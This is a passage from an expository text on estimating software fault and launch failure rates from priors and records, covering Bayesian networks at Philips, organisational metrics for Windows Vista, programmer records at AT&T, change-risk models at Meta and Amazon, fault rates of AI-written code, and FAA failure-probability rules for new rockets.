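| 40 | under 0.1% | 5 | 5 | 45 |

A module in which testers found 3 faults is more worrying here than one in which they found 40. Both modules most likely had poor developers, but the testers were most likely poor in the first and good in the second. If the manager knows that testing was good, the expected number of faults remaining after testers find 3 drops from 32 to 1.

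A rating is less informative than certain knowledge, though. Suppose managers rate the testing correctly in 80% of cases. If testers find 3 faults and the manager rates the testing as good, the expected number of faults left falls only from 32 to 26. The estimate also depends on the assumption that the quality of the developers is unrelated to that of the testers. If both groups are of the same quality in 80% of projects, because good companies tend to hire well for both jobs, the expected number left after testers find 3 faults is 38 rather than 32, before anyone rates the testing.

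### The trial at Philips

In 2004 and 2005, Philips tried the network on completed consumer-electronics projects at its software centre in Bangalore. According to the published evaluation (Fenton 2007), the researchers chose 30 of 116 projects, looking for reliable data, a commercial product, a size within the model's range and key staff who were still available for interview. These criteria are reasonable but may favour well-run projects. Fenton, Neil and colleagues published the data for 31 projects in *Project Data Incorporating Qualitative Factors for Improved Software Defect Prediction*.

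For each project, the project manager, the quality manager or another senior member of staff filled in a questionnaire with 27 ratings. Some ratings had fairly objective definitions. For example, the experience of the staff who wrote the specification counted as "very high" if they had more than three years in that kind of work and extensive knowledge of the product area. To rate the review procedure, the respondent answered ten yes-or-no questions, and ten yeses counted as "very high". Other questions asked for an opinion, such as how motivated the team was.

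The researchers entered everything except the number of faults, and the network produced a probability distribution for the number that independent testers would find. They compared the median with the actual number. They measured accuracy by R², the share of the variation in the actual numbers that a straight-line relationship with the medians accounts for. The first version scored 0.88, and the revised version scored 0.93, which the researchers called outstanding.

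R² doesn't measure systematic errors, so a network that always predicted twice the true number of faults would score a perfect 1. Fenton's line through the results shows that the first version greatly overestimated small numbers of faults and underestimated large ones. The table gives two typical predictions read off each published line. It also includes a regression that the researchers fitted to the same projects for comparison.

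| Method | R² | Prediction for a project with 50 faults | Prediction for a project with 1,900 faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| First network | 0.88 | 248 | 1,286 |
| Regression on size and seven ratings | 0.82 | 138 | 1,710 |
| Revised network | 0.93 | 134 | 1,739 |

For a project with 50 faults, even the revised network typically predicted more than twice that number. This matters for quite a few projects, since testers found fewer than 100 faults in eight of the 31 projects.

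An early analysis, done when the trial had 32 projects, broke down the prediction errors by project size. Predictions were within 30% of the true number for projects of 10,000 to 90,000 lines, and within 20% for those of 50,000 to 87,000 lines. They were off by more than 70% for projects below 5,000 lines, and by 40% to 80% for those of 5,000 to 10,000 lines and those above 90,000. In the published data, 10 of the 29 projects with a known size fall outside the range of 10,000 to 90,000 lines.

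### Ratings made after the event

The trial was retrospective. Philips had finished all the projects between 2001 and 2004, so the people who rated the teams may already have known how many faults the testers had found. Some questions were almost about that number itself, such as whether reviews of the specification had found a high density of faults, and how many faults formal testing had found compared with intuitive or random testing. The researchers collected the data in two rounds. In the second, they interviewed the projects' quality leaders in more detail, which Fenton says improved both the data and the predictions.

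The published ratings don't show an obvious effect of hindsight. Respondents rated the quality of the programmers' code as high in the three projects with the most faults. Optimism may be a bigger problem. Respondents rated the team's motivation as high in 25 of the 31 projects and never rated it below medium, so this rating gives the network very little information.

The researchers also changed the model after seeing the results. Many of the projects extended software that already contained faults, but the first network used a default number for these faults. This raised predictions for small projects and possibly lowered them for large ones. The researchers added a phase to represent the old code, and the revised network scored 0.93. The change makes sense, and a careful analyst might have made it beforehand, but the new score comes from the same projects that revealed the problem. The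 paper on the project data reports 0.93 and says that the researchers built the model before collecting the data, but it doesn't mention the revision. The first network's 0.88 is closer to a real forecast, though its absolute errors were large.

The two papers also disagree about whether the network was tested in the organisation that built it. Fenton and colleagues say the validation shows that a model built within one organisation can predict new projects there. Fenton's evaluation says that one development centre built the model and another tried it, and that the two were "effectively separate organisations" apart from their parent company. If the second account is right, the trial is better evidence that the network can be used elsewhere, at least within Philips.

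### How much of the fit comes from size

Large projects have more faults, so any method that uses project size will predict faults fairly well. In their preprint, Fenton and colleagues report an R² of 0.78 for a regression on size alone and 0.82 when seven ratings are added. But extra inputs raise R² when the regression is fitted to the same data. After the standard correction for the number of inputs, the scores are about 0.77 for size alone and 0.76 with the ratings, so the ratings added nothing to the regression. The published version leaves this comparison out.

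The network may use the ratings better than the regression does, because in the network a poor team can multiply the number of faults in a large project, while in the regression it adds the same number to a project of any size. The first network's score of 0.88 is consistent with this.

Three very large projects, each with more than 1,500 faults, strongly influence all these scores. Without them, the published data give an R² of only 0.38 for size alone. Neither 2007 paper gives the network's score without these projects, so it is hard to tell from the papers how well the ratings distinguish between projects of ordinary size.

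Independent testers found 129 faults in one project of about 50,000 lines and 928 in another of similar size. The respondent rated the developers' experience and the quality of their code as high in the first project and very low in the second, which could explain the difference. Differences in testing could also explain it, because the independent testers' experience was low in the first project and very high in the second. The trial could not test whether the first project had good software or many faults that its inexperienced testers missed.

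The trial compared the network's predictions only with the number of faults found in testing, so it couldn't show how well the network predicts the number left. A company needs that second number when deciding whether to release a product. To check those predictions, Philips would have had to follow the same products after release and record both the faults customers reported and how much they used the products.

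### Use by other companies and networks learned from data

Fenton and colleagues say that Motorola, Siemens and Philips have all reported accurate predictions with networks of this kind. Others can check the Philips trial by downloading the project data and the network from the researchers' web page, *Dataset and Bayesian Net Model for Fenton et al*.

Moving a network to a new company can take considerable work. *Software Project and Quality Modelling Using Bayesian Networks* (Fenton, Hearty and colleagues, 2010) describes two problems at Philips. The original network measured size in function points, which count what a program does for its users, but Philips counted lines of code. The researchers first converted one measure into the other, which added so much uncertainty that they eventually rewrote that part of the network. Managers also tended to rate both an overall quality, such as testing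 quality, and the signs of it, such as the testers' experience. Once the overall quality has a definite value, the signs no longer affect the rest of the network. The researchers solved this by turning many of the signs into causes, which the managers found easier to understand.

Early networks also made large errors on projects of unusual size, because the software grouped numbers into wide intervals. It treated a module of 51,000 lines the same as one of 99,000. In a test with 4,000 faults and a detection rate of 71%, the network predicted 14,853 remaining faults instead of 1,160. A newer algorithm that chooses the intervals automatically gave the correct figure.

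In the 2010 chapter, Fenton and colleagues accept the criticism that the earlier models work well only in the setting they were built for. They therefore designed another network that starts from a company's own past fault rate and adjusts it for differences in the new project. In one example, the forecast is 0.056 faults per function point. It rises to 0.062 if the project is as complex as any the company has attempted, and to 0.073 if the deadline pressure is also as high as possible. The sizes of these adjustments come mainly from questionnaires that managers and researchers filled in, so the example reflects their beliefs about deadlines rather than a measured effect.

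Other researchers have built much of the network from company records. Tosun Mısırlı (2012) used data from a telecommunications company and a maker of business software in the thesis *Modelling Software Reliability Using Hybrid Bayesian Networks*. The networks used measurements for development and testing, and staff surveys only for how teams specified requirements. Tosun Mısırlı used statistical tests on the data, instead of experts' opinions, to choose which quantities to connect. The thesis concludes that models built on expert judgement may predict less well than statistical ones, and that companies should rely first on their own data and use experts to strengthen it. Li and Leung, in *Predicting Fault-proneness of Object-Oriented System Developed with Agile Process*, also propose learning a network from data, to predict which parts of a program are likely to be faulty.

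Learning from records avoids some of the problems with ratings, since a log of code changes isn't affected by what a manager thinks of the team. But it requires a company to have kept suitable records over several releases. A new company, or one that has never recorded its faults, has little choice but to start with judgement.

### Failure rates for military vehicles

Fenton and Neil had used ratings in a similar way for hardware. With two colleagues, they built the Transport Reliability Assessment Calculation System (TRACS), which dates from 1999, to predict how often military vehicles will break down. They built it partly because conventional predictions ignored the quality of design and manufacturing and so tended to be too optimistic. *Comment* (Fenton and Neil, 2006), a response to Bedford and colleagues' article on expert elicitation, reports that QinetiQ was still using TRACS routinely.

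TRACS first uses a hierarchical model to estimate a failure rate for each family of similar components, so a new gearbox starts with a rate learned from earlier gearboxes. It then combines the components' rates into a distribution for the whole vehicle. As the project goes on, it updates this distribution with results from prototype tests, system trials and preproduction vehicles. At every stage, experts adjust the predictions for factors such as the competence of subcontractors, the quality of the risk analysis and design documents, and the reputation and skills of the staff.

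An example with invented figures shows how these steps fit together. Suppose earlier gearboxes failed twice per 10,000 km on average, and the analyst gives this record the weight of 4 failures in 20,000 km. Experts consider the new subcontractor weak and raise the expected rate by half, to 3 failures per 10,000 km. If the analyst keeps the weight at 4 failures, the matching distance falls to 13,333 km. In trials, the new gearbox fails once in 10,000 km. The updated rate is 5 failures in 23,333 km, or 2.1 per 10,000 km. Without the experts' adjustment, it would be 1.7 per 10,000 km.

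After a longer trial with 10 failures in 100,000 km, the two estimates would be 1.24 and 1.17. The experts' opinion therefore matters most when the buyer is still choosing a supplier.

As in an audit, the experts could count the same evidence twice, for example if most of the earlier gearboxes came from the same weak subcontractor. A mistake about the main contractor would be more serious, because it would affect the whole vehicle. Suppose a vehicle has 100 components with equal expected failure rates, each uncertain by 50%. If the errors are independent, they largely cancel out, and the total is uncertain by 5%. But if the experts overrate the company that designed all 100 components, every estimated failure rate will be too low, and these errors won't cancel out.

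Vehicle assessors may have less reason to be generous than the managers at Philips, who were rating their own projects. Fenton and Neil point out that the assessors often work for a customer or a procurement agency, and may have experience of similar products from the same supplier or its competitors. They can also compare the supplier's earlier promises with what it delivered.

Bedford and colleagues warned about bias in experts' probabilities. Fenton and Neil reply that critics have exaggerated this problem and too often use it as an excuse for avoiding Bayesian models. They argue that when a customer has little data, someone must still make a judgement, and a Bayesian network at least makes the assumptions visible. They say such predictions can in principle be verified, but they report no comparison between TRACS forecasts and the failures of vehicles in service.

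## Developer and company records as predictors of faults in Windows and telephone software

Microsoft and the telephone company AT&T kept records of who had changed which code, and of the faults and failures that followed. Researchers at both companies could therefore predict where faults and failures would occur and then compare their predictions with the actual counts, which users of expert ratings mostly had not done.

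Researchers often judge predictions of faulty files by two figures, precision and recall. Suppose 20 of a system's 100 files turn out to be faulty, and a model flagged 25 files, including 15 of the faulty ones. *Precision* is the share of flagged files that are faulty, which is 15/25, or 60%. *Recall* is the share of faulty files that the model flagged, which is 15/20, or 75%. Flagging every file would give a recall of 100% but a precision of only 20%, so neither figure is much use without the other.

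### Who edited Windows Vista

Nagappan, Murphy and Basili (2008), in *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality*, studied the 3,404 binaries (compiled program files) in Windows Vista. They combined Microsoft's staff records with its log of code changes to calculate eight measures for each binary. They explained the measures with an imaginary company of 100 people in three divisions, whose engineers have edited one binary 250 times.

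| Measure | How to calculate it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | People who edited the binary and still work at the company | 32 |
| Ex-engineers | People who edited it and left before the release | 0 |
| Edits | Number of times anyone edited its source code | 250 |
| Depth of ownership | Level in the hierarchy of the "owner", whose staff made over 75% of the edits | 2 |
| Size of the owner's group | People who report to the owner, as a share of the owner's division | 7/30 |
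| Edits from one division | Share of edits made by the owner's division | 200/250 |
| Engineers from one group | Share of the editing engineers who report to the owner | 5/32 |
| Divisions involved | Number of divisions that made more than 10% of the edits | 2 |

These measures describe how many people worked on a binary and how far apart they were in the company, not how good any engineer is.

Nagappan and colleagues classed a binary as failure-prone if its failures in the first six months after release exceeded a statistical threshold. They used logistic regression to estimate the probability that a binary was failure-prone from the eight measures, fitting the model to a random two-thirds of the binaries and testing it on the other third. They repeated this with 50 random splits and built models from other kinds of data for comparison.

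| Data used by the model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational structure | 86.2% | 84.0% |
| Amount and frequency of code changes | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| Code complexity | 79.3% | 66.0% |
| Dependencies between binaries | 74.4% | 69.9% |
| Share of code covered by tests | 83.8% | 54.4% |
| Faults found before release | 73.8% | 62.9% |

The organisational model did best on both figures, and the faults that testers had already found were among the weaker predictors. The gap between the first two rows is weaker evidence about organisations than it looks, because both models use the number of edits. Nagappan and colleagues say that the 7.6-point lead in precision means several hundred more binaries classified correctly, but precision concerns only the flagged binaries, and their figure would be about right if the lead applied to all 3,404.

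The study split the binaries at random, so the tested and untested ones are exchangeable, which is the ideal case for a forecast. A manager deciding whether to release Vista would not have had six months of failure data for two-thirds of its binaries, and would have needed a model fitted to an earlier version of Windows. The study did not test such a model.

### Most faults in a fifth of the files

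At AT&T, Thomas Ostrand, Elaine Weyuker and Robert Bell used data from earlier releases to predict faults in the next one, as a manager would have to. Their standard model used a file's size, age, past changes and past faults. In a 2005 study of two large systems, the 20% of files that the model ranked highest contained on average 83% of the faults found in the next release, and never less than 71%. Testers who knew only the average fault rate would spread their effort evenly, so four-fifths of it would go to files with about a sixth of the faults.

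Ostrand, Weyuker and Bell then asked, in *Programmer-based fault prediction* (2010), whether knowing who changed a file helps predict faults. They analysed the change reports of 107 programmers over 16 releases. A follow-up covered three systems with 18 releases each and more than 11,000 files in total. For each programmer they calculated a "buggy file ratio", the share of files the programmer modified in one release that had faults in the next. If 6 of 20 modified files had faults, the ratio was 30%.

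Many programmers' ratios varied widely from release to release. In the follow-up, adding these ratios to the standard model improved its predictions by less than 0.13% on one measure and not at all on another. Adding the number of different people who had ever changed each file helped slightly more, raising the share of faults in the top 20% of files by up to 2%.

### How both results can hold

People seem to matter a great deal in the Vista study and hardly at all in the AT&T studies because the studies addressed different questions. Nagappan and colleagues measured how many people worked on a Vista binary and how they were organised. The nearest equivalent at AT&T, the number of people who had changed a file, improved predictions more than an individual developer's record, which added almost nothing.

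At Microsoft, researchers compared organisational measures with code measures, whereas at AT&T they added the programmer's record to a model that already included the file's history. If one careless programmer has maintained a file for years, its past faults already reflect that carelessness, so the programmer's record adds little to the prediction. The record might be more useful for a new file, which has no history.

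The buggy file ratio is also imprecise, because a fault counts against everyone who modified the file in the previous release, including people whose changes were correct.

### Ownership and experience

Later studies at Microsoft looked at code ownership, which is how far one person is responsible for a piece of code. In *Don’t Touch My Code! Examining the Effects of Ownership on Software Quality*, Bird, Nagappan and colleagues defined a minor contributor as anyone who had made less than 5% of the changes to a binary. In both Windows Vista and Windows 7, the number of minor contributors and the main contributor's share of the changes were related to faults before release and failures after it. In *An Analysis of the Effect of Code Ownership on Software Quality*, Gall, Devanbu and colleagues (2010) also found such relationships in the Eclipse programming tool and the Firefox browser, but their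 strength depended on how the project was run.

A study of open-source projects by Foucault and colleagues then found no effect of ownership at the level of single files. Greiler, Herzig and Czerwonka (2015), in *Code Ownership and Software Quality*, pointed out that this study had kept the 5% threshold, which makes sense for a large binary with dozens of contributors but not for a file with three. They raised the threshold to 50% and examined files from four Microsoft products. Their ownership measures identified files with at least one fixed bug with a median precision of 74% but a recall of only 38%, so they missed most of the faulty files. For whole directories, precision was 76% and recall was 60%.

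Even a company with a long history may have little direct evidence about the people working on a given component. Nagappan and colleagues report that, during Vista's development, an average of 31 engineers worked on each binary carried over from an earlier version of Windows. Only two of them had worked on the same binary for Windows Server 2003, the previous release, and 14 had never contributed code to a released version of Windows.

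### From 3 faults in 20 changes to a prior

Suppose a company has 40 developers who have each made 20 changes, and 40 of the 800 changes introduced a fault, a group rate of 5%. One developer introduced 3 faults in 20 changes, a raw rate of 15%. The company wants to estimate the chance that this developer's next change will introduce a fault.

That depends on how much developers really differ. Suppose their raw rates have a standard deviation of 5.7 percentage points. Much of this is luck. If every developer had a true rate of exactly 5%, the raw rates would still have a standard deviation of √(0.05 × 0.95/20), or 4.9 points. Subtracting one variance from the other leaves a standard deviation of about 3 points for the true rates. A beta distribution with mean m and standard deviation s has

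prior weight = m × (1 − m)/s² − 1

With m = 0.05 and s = 0.03, the weight is about 50, so the prior for any developer in this company is roughly Beta(2.5, 47.5).

Suppose the prior for a developer's fault rate is Beta(2.5, 47.5), whose mean is the group rate of 5%. After 3 faults in 20 changes, the distribution becomes Beta(5.5, 64.5), so the developer's next untested change has a 7.9% chance of being faulty, about half the raw rate of 15%. For a colleague with 20 clean changes, the chance is 3.6% rather than zero. This pull towards the group rate is called shrinkage. It is reasonable here because, if all 40 developers were equally good, about three of them would still have 3 or more faults in 20 changes by chance.

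The amount of shrinkage depends on the true spread between developers, which is hard to estimate. With 40 equally good developers, luck alone would produce a spread of 5.7 points or more about one time in ten, so even 800 changes are only weak evidence that these developers differ. If the true spread were only 1 point, the prior weight would be about 470 and the developer's estimate would be 5.4%. If it were 6 points, the weight would be 12 and the estimate 11%. The AT&T results are consistent with a small spread, at least after the model accounts for each file's history.

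### When good programmers get the hardest code

A developer's fault record depends on the difficulty of the work as well as on skill, and managers don't assign work at random. Suppose an average developer introduces a fault in 10% of changes to difficult code and 2% of changes to easy code, and a very good developer halves both rates. If the average developer makes 5 difficult changes and 15 easy ones, the expected number of faults is 0.8. If the very good developer makes 18 difficult changes and 2 easy ones, it is 0.92. The very good developer therefore has the worse expected record, and collecting more data won't correct this.

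A fairer method compares each developer's faults with the number an average colleague would have introduced on the same work. Suppose the developer with 3 faults in 20 changes had worked only on files where 10% of changes introduce a fault, so an average colleague would have introduced 2. A model can multiply each file's usual rate by a factor for the developer, with the same relative spread between developers as before. This developer's factor is about 1.2, and the chance of a fault in their next change to an ordinary file is 6% instead of 7.9%.

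Correcting a developer's fault count for the difficulty of the files they worked on requires a good measure of difficulty. If the company estimates difficulty from a file's past faults, it will excuse a careless programmer who has always worked on that file, because the programmer's own faults make the file look difficult. A developer's low fault count, like a project's, can also reflect weak tests or few users.

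### Models that fail on another project

A new project has no fault record, so its managers may want to use another project's record to predict faults. *Cross-project defect prediction* describes a 2009 experiment in which Zimmermann and his colleagues trained models on one project and tested them on another. They ran 622 combinations of 12 systems, including Firefox, Internet Explorer and parts of Windows. Only 21 combinations (3.4%) met their standard for success, which required precision, recall and accuracy (the share of all classifications that were right) each to be above 75%.

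The criterion was so strict that four of the six Vista models would have failed it on precision or recall, even though the researchers trained and tested them on the same product. But some models failed badly. A model trained on Internet Explorer found only 4% of the faulty components in Firefox, while a model trained on Firefox found 88% of those in Internet Explorer, with a precision of 76%. Even between two browsers, prediction could work in one direction and fail in the other.

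Herbold, Trautsch and Grabowski (2017), in *A Comparative Study to Benchmark Cross-project Defect Prediction Approaches*, repeated 24 published methods for predicting faults in one project from data on others, and found that they seldom performed well enough for practical use. Herbold (2018), in *Benchmarking cross-project defect prediction approaches with costs metrics*, compared 26 methods by what they would save a company, and found that treating everything as faulty was a better policy on average.

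The kind of information worth collecting tends to carry over from one system to another. *Revisiting Process versus Product Metrics* (Majumder, Mody and Menzies, 2020) examined 722,471 code changes from 700 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Measures of how people had developed the code predicted faults better than measures of the code itself, as earlier and much smaller studies had found.

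These experiments tested models that pick out faulty components, but an average fault rate borrowed from another project can be just as misleading. Suppose another project had 100 faulty changes out of 2,000. Treating that project as identical to the new one gives a Beta(100, 1900) prior. But if projects' true rates typically differ by 4 percentage points, the formula for the prior weight gives less than 30, so the 2,000 borrowed changes should count as fewer than 30 of the new project's own. If testers then check 100 of the new project's changes and find 10 faulty, the heavier prior raises the estimate only from 5% to 5.2%, while the lighter one raises it to 8.9%.

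### Predicting risky changes at Meta and Amazon

Large firms now apply fault prediction to each code change before it goes live. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes the system at Meta, Facebook's owner. Its original model was a logistic regression on about a dozen facts, such as the size of the change, the author's experience with the file and whether the file had been involved in earlier incidents. On past data, the 10% of changes it rated riskiest included 27.9% of those that had caused severe incidents. The figure rose to about 42% with a language model that Meta had trained on past changes and that read the code itself.

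Most warnings are still false alarms, because incidents are rare. Liu, Jabre and colleagues (2026), in *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes*, report about two outages per thousand changes at Meta. At that rate, about 20 of every 10,000 changes cause an outage. If the system stops the riskiest 1,000, it catches about 8 of those 20. A change with a warning has a 0.8% chance of causing an outage, compared with 0.13% for a change without one and 0.2% for changes overall. Precision is therefore under 1%, compared with 86% for Vista, where failure-prone binaries were far more common.

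*Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from Amazon's streaming service that leaves out developers' records, both to protect privacy and to cover new projects that have no history. The model uses only the change itself, including the complexity of the code and breaches of coding style. In tests on 2,980 past changes, it had a precision of 93% and a recall of 79%. Measures of how many lines had changed added nothing useful. Like the Vista study, this one split its data at random, so the model could learn from changes made after the ones it was predicting, and its accuracy on future changes may be lower.

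About 5% of the changes at the streaming service led to an incident that required a formal review, which is 25 times Meta's rate for outages. The two firms count different things, which is another reason to be cautious about using another company's base rate.

### Fault rates of AI-written code

Developers increasingly use AI agents to write and edit code, run tests and submit the result for review. Studies disagree about whether this code has more faults. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared over 500,000 samples and found that the AI-generated code was simpler and more repetitive but had more high-risk security vulnerabilities, while the human code had more problems that make maintenance harder. *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (2026) cites a study by the company CodeRabbit of 470 proposed changes to open-source projects, which found 1.7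 times as many issues in AI-generated code as in human-written code.

More recent evidence from real projects is more favourable to AI agents. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced fixed bugs back to the changes that introduced them. AI agents' contributions contained a slightly lower share of such changes than human contributions did, and the agents' share fell over time, possibly because the models improved. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared five agents and reported that, on several measures of code quality and later maintenance, they differed more from one another than from human developers. Using a single prior for all AI-written code would therefore be about as crude as using one for all human-written code.

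All these comparisons depend on knowing who wrote each change. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, found 850,157 code changes that carried some trace of Claude Code, an agent made by Anthropic. Only 3.3% of them came from an account that identified the author as an AI. Counting unlabelled AI code as human makes the two groups' fault rates look closer than they are. If AI changes were faulty 8% of the time and human changes 4%, but AI had written 30% of the changes labelled human, the apparent human rate would be 5.2%. The AI rate would then seem about 1.5 times the human rate instead of twice.

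### The record of a model that will soon be replaced

A developer's record predicted faults poorly even when the developer wrote all the code. It is a worse predictor once the developer starts using an AI agent, because the recorded faults came from a different way of working. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that changes per developer rose by 51% in a year and that the average change by a human author doubled in size. AI agents accounted for over 80% of the growth.

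Meta keeps records for tasks as well as people. One of its AI tools works from "runbooks", which are standing instructions for a particular job, such as removing unused code. Changes from a runbook can go live without human review only if, over the past 60 days, the runbook has caused no production incidents, had few changes reversed or rejected, and produced some minimum number of changes. Each change must also pass an automated review and, under the standard policy, have a low risk score.

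Adams and colleagues report that changes handled by the automated review system, which also covers some human-written code, caused incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes. Much of that gap comes from selecting safer changes. In Meta's 2024 tests, the safer half of all changes caused about 11% of severe incidents, or one-eighth as many as the riskier half, before anyone altered how they were reviewed.

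A clean record is also weaker evidence than it seems when incidents are rare. A runbook with Meta's average incident rate of 0.2% has a 55% chance of getting through 300 changes without an incident, while one with a rate of 1% has only a 5% chance. A run of 300 clean changes is therefore good evidence against a rate of 1% or more, but it can't show that a runbook is better than average.

AI agents build up records quickly. The tool that uses runbooks was producing about 3,000 accepted changes a week, while a human developer might need months to make 20. But the company may replace the underlying model before it has used much of that evidence. The old model's results then become a borrowed record, and the same formula gives their weight. Suppose the old model introduced faults in 30 of 1,000 changes, and fault rates typically differ by 2 percentage points from one version to the next. The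 1,000 changes then count as much as about 72 changes by the new model. If the new model introduces a fault in 1 of its first 100 changes, its estimated fault rate is 1.8%, compared with 2.8% if the two records are added together at full weight.

The figure of 2 points is the least reliable part of the estimate, because a company can estimate it only after following several versions on similar work. If the versions improve steadily, the prior should have a lower mean as well as less weight.

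## Failure estimates for new rockets based on the developer's experience

A rocket that breaks up or flies off course can drop debris on bystanders. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches in the United States, therefore requires operators to analyse the risk to the public before a flight. They multiply the probability of a failure by the harm it would do, so doubling the probability doubles the calculated risk. Operators can estimate that probability from a rocket's own record if it has flown a hundred times, but a new rocket has no record. Engineers can test its engines and tanks on the ground, but they can't test the whole system in flight until the first launch.

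In October 2000 the FAA proposed assigning every new rocket a failure probability of 0.31 for its first 15 flights and 0.10 for the next 15, after which the operator would use the rocket's actual failure rate. The two fixed values did not depend on who had built the rocket or how its early flights had gone. A rocket with 14 successes in a row would still have been assigned a 31% chance of failing on its next flight, whereas updating a flat prior on those successes gives 1/16, or about 6%.

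### The first two flights

The FAA later called that proposal rigid. The FAA's *Guide to Probability of Failure Analysis for New Expendable Launch Vehicles* (2005) sets out a more flexible method, based on a study of launches around the world from 1980 to 2002. In that study, a rocket's chance of failure on its first and second launches depended heavily on the developer's experience. Operators with no previous successful launch failed in 8 of 11 attempts (73%), while experienced developers failed in 5 of 18 (28%). If experience made no difference, a gap at least this large in favour of experienced developers would arise by chance about 2% of the time.

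A developer could qualify as "experienced" with little flight history. It needed one earlier rocket with a failure probability of 33% or less in the FAA's table, and two successes in two flights were enough for that.

For a rocket with fewer than two flights, the operator starts with the record of rockets "developed and launched in similar circumstances". Similarity can depend on the design, the development process, the team's experience, the operator's earlier rockets and the country. The FAA admitted that there were too few launches to divide them by all five factors.

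The operator then takes the upper end of a 60% confidence interval for the failure probability. For the inexperienced group, this is about 86%, the failure probability at which 8 or fewer failures in 11 launches would happen 20% of the time. For the experienced group, it is about 40%. Both figures are well above the raw failure rates of 73% and 28%, because the FAA wanted a cautious number for a safety calculation rather than a best guess.

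The same limits are percentiles of beta distributions. The upper limit for 8 failures in 11 is the 80th percentile of Beta(9, 3), whereas updating a flat prior would give Beta(9, 4). The FAA's rule therefore amounts to adding one imaginary failure and no imaginary success, then taking a pessimistic percentile of the resulting distribution.

The FAA could adjust this baseline for the operator's experience and other factors, and it accepted expert opinion case by case. It also allowed Bayesian methods that combine the flight history of similar rockets with qualitative ratings of the developer.

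### The ninth flight

From the third flight onward, the operator looks up the failure estimate in a table based only on the rocket's own record. Each entry is the midpoint of a 60% confidence interval or, if there have been no failures, half of an 80% upper limit. The estimate is 0.28 after two successes and 0.72 after two failures. After two successes, the estimate for a new developer's rocket therefore drops from 0.86 to 0.28, and the estimate for an experienced developer's rocket drops from 0.40 to 0.28. The method stops using the developer's experience at this stage, even though two flights are hardly enough data to replace it.

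Experts can adjust the estimate to account for some of the missing detail. In the FAA's examples, a failure that revealed poor quality control might be given more weight than other failures, and a successful repair might lower the estimate. Conditions on the day of launch can also matter. Before the space shuttle Challenger was lost, hot gas had leaked past the rubber seals of the shuttle's boosters more often in cold weather, so the failure estimate for a cold launch should have been higher than the average from past launches. The adjusted figure had to stay within the limits in the table.

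For a rocket that has failed twice in eight flights, the table gives limits of 0.10 and 0.46 on the probability that the ninth flight fails, with a midpoint of 0.28. The FAA also accepted an estimate from a flat prior, which is (2 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 0.30.

Neither figure depends on who built the rocket. A prior based on experience would start from the failure rates of 73% and 28%, but the analyst must still choose how much weight to give it. Counting every past launch in full gives weights of 11 and 18. If the true failure rates of developers within each group differ by about 20 percentage points, the formula used earlier for programmers' fault rates gives a weight of about 4 for each group.

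| Method | Ninth flight, inexperienced developer | Ninth flight, experienced developer |
|---|---|---|
| FAA table | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Flat prior | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Experience-based prior, weight 1 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Experience-based prior, weight 4 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| Experience-based prior, full weight | 0.53 | 0.27 |

The choice of weight hardly matters for the experienced developer, because the rocket's own failure rate of 25% is close to the group's. For the inexperienced developer, the estimate ranges from 0.30 to 0.53, and the highest value is outside the limits that the FAA allowed. Giving the 11 launches full weight is also hard to defend, because they show how inexperienced developers do at the start. By the ninth flight, engineers have had eight chances to find and fix faults, so the early launches and the ninth are not exchangeable.

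Two outside teams reviewed a draft of the guide, and both considered the approach valid given how little data was available. One found that parts of the method did not meet the standards of classical statistics, but that there was too little data to meet them. The other reviewer, the statistician Valen Johnson, also developed a Bayesian alternative.

### Priors from other rockets

The FAA cited a 2004 paper by Seth Guikema and Elisabeth Paté-Cornell as an example of an acceptable Bayesian method. According to *Bayesian Reliability Estimation of a New Expendable Launch Vehicle* (Hong and Kim, 2014), Guikema and Paté-Cornell started with a flat prior for each of a range of rockets launched between 1999 and 2001 and updated it with that rocket's launch record. They averaged the resulting distributions to get the prior for a new rocket, which they therefore expected to perform like a typical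 existing one.

Hong and Kim argue that complete launch records make a new rocket look too reliable, because developers remove faults as flights accumulate. About 90% of all launches since 1957 had succeeded, but South Korea's first rocket failed twice before it succeeded in January 2013. Hong and Kim used only the first two flights of the first rocket developed by each of 13 countries or groups of countries. Fifteen of these 26 flights failed. Following the FAA, they took the upper 60% limit, 0.673, as the chance that a new developer's first launch fails.

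They then chose a Beta(0.673, 0.327) prior, which counts as one imaginary flight, so that the new rocket's own results would soon outweigh it. The chance that the second launch fails drops to 34% if the first succeeds and rises to 84% if the first fails. With the full weight of 26 flights, one launch would barely have changed the estimate.

Of the 13 rockets in Hong and Kim's list, the seven that first flew between 1957 and 1970 failed on 7 of 14 flights, and the six that first flew in 1979 or later failed on 8 of 12. The numbers are small, but they show no sign that a country's first rocket has become safer. They therefore don't support the argument, made in The Space Review in 2006, that the earliest launches are a poor guide to modern rockets because engineers must have learned something since.

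In *A hierarchical model for estimating the early reliability of complex systems*, Johnson, Moosman and Cotter (2005) offer an alternative that uses the developer's experience for longer than the FAA's table does. Their model has a "quality" index that separates experienced from inexperienced manufacturers, and the two groups have different failure probabilities for the first few launches. After that, the model pools their results, on the grounds that the inexperienced manufacturers have gained experience. With suitable priors, it also reproduces the way reliability improves from flight to flight. The paper carries a disclaimer that neither the FAA nor the US Air Force had endorsed its methods or results.

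### The current rule and the 2025 draft

The FAA (2026) announced in March that all US commercial launch licences now come under a single set of rules, Part 450. Its section on failure probability, 14 CFR 450.131, requires the estimate for a rocket or stage with fewer than two flights to account for all earlier flights of vehicles developed and launched in similar circumstances. From two flights onward, the estimate must account for all the rocket or stage's own flights "in a statistically valid manner". The section sets no fixed probabilities.

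In August 2025 the FAA published *Probability of Failure Analysis*, draft guidance on estimating these failure rates. The FAA no longer treats the old table as a preferred method because it leaves out prior information about the vehicle and the operator. It recommends that operators usually keep using data from similar rockets even after their own has flown several times, and describes a Bayesian update as a common way to combine those data with the rocket's own flight record.

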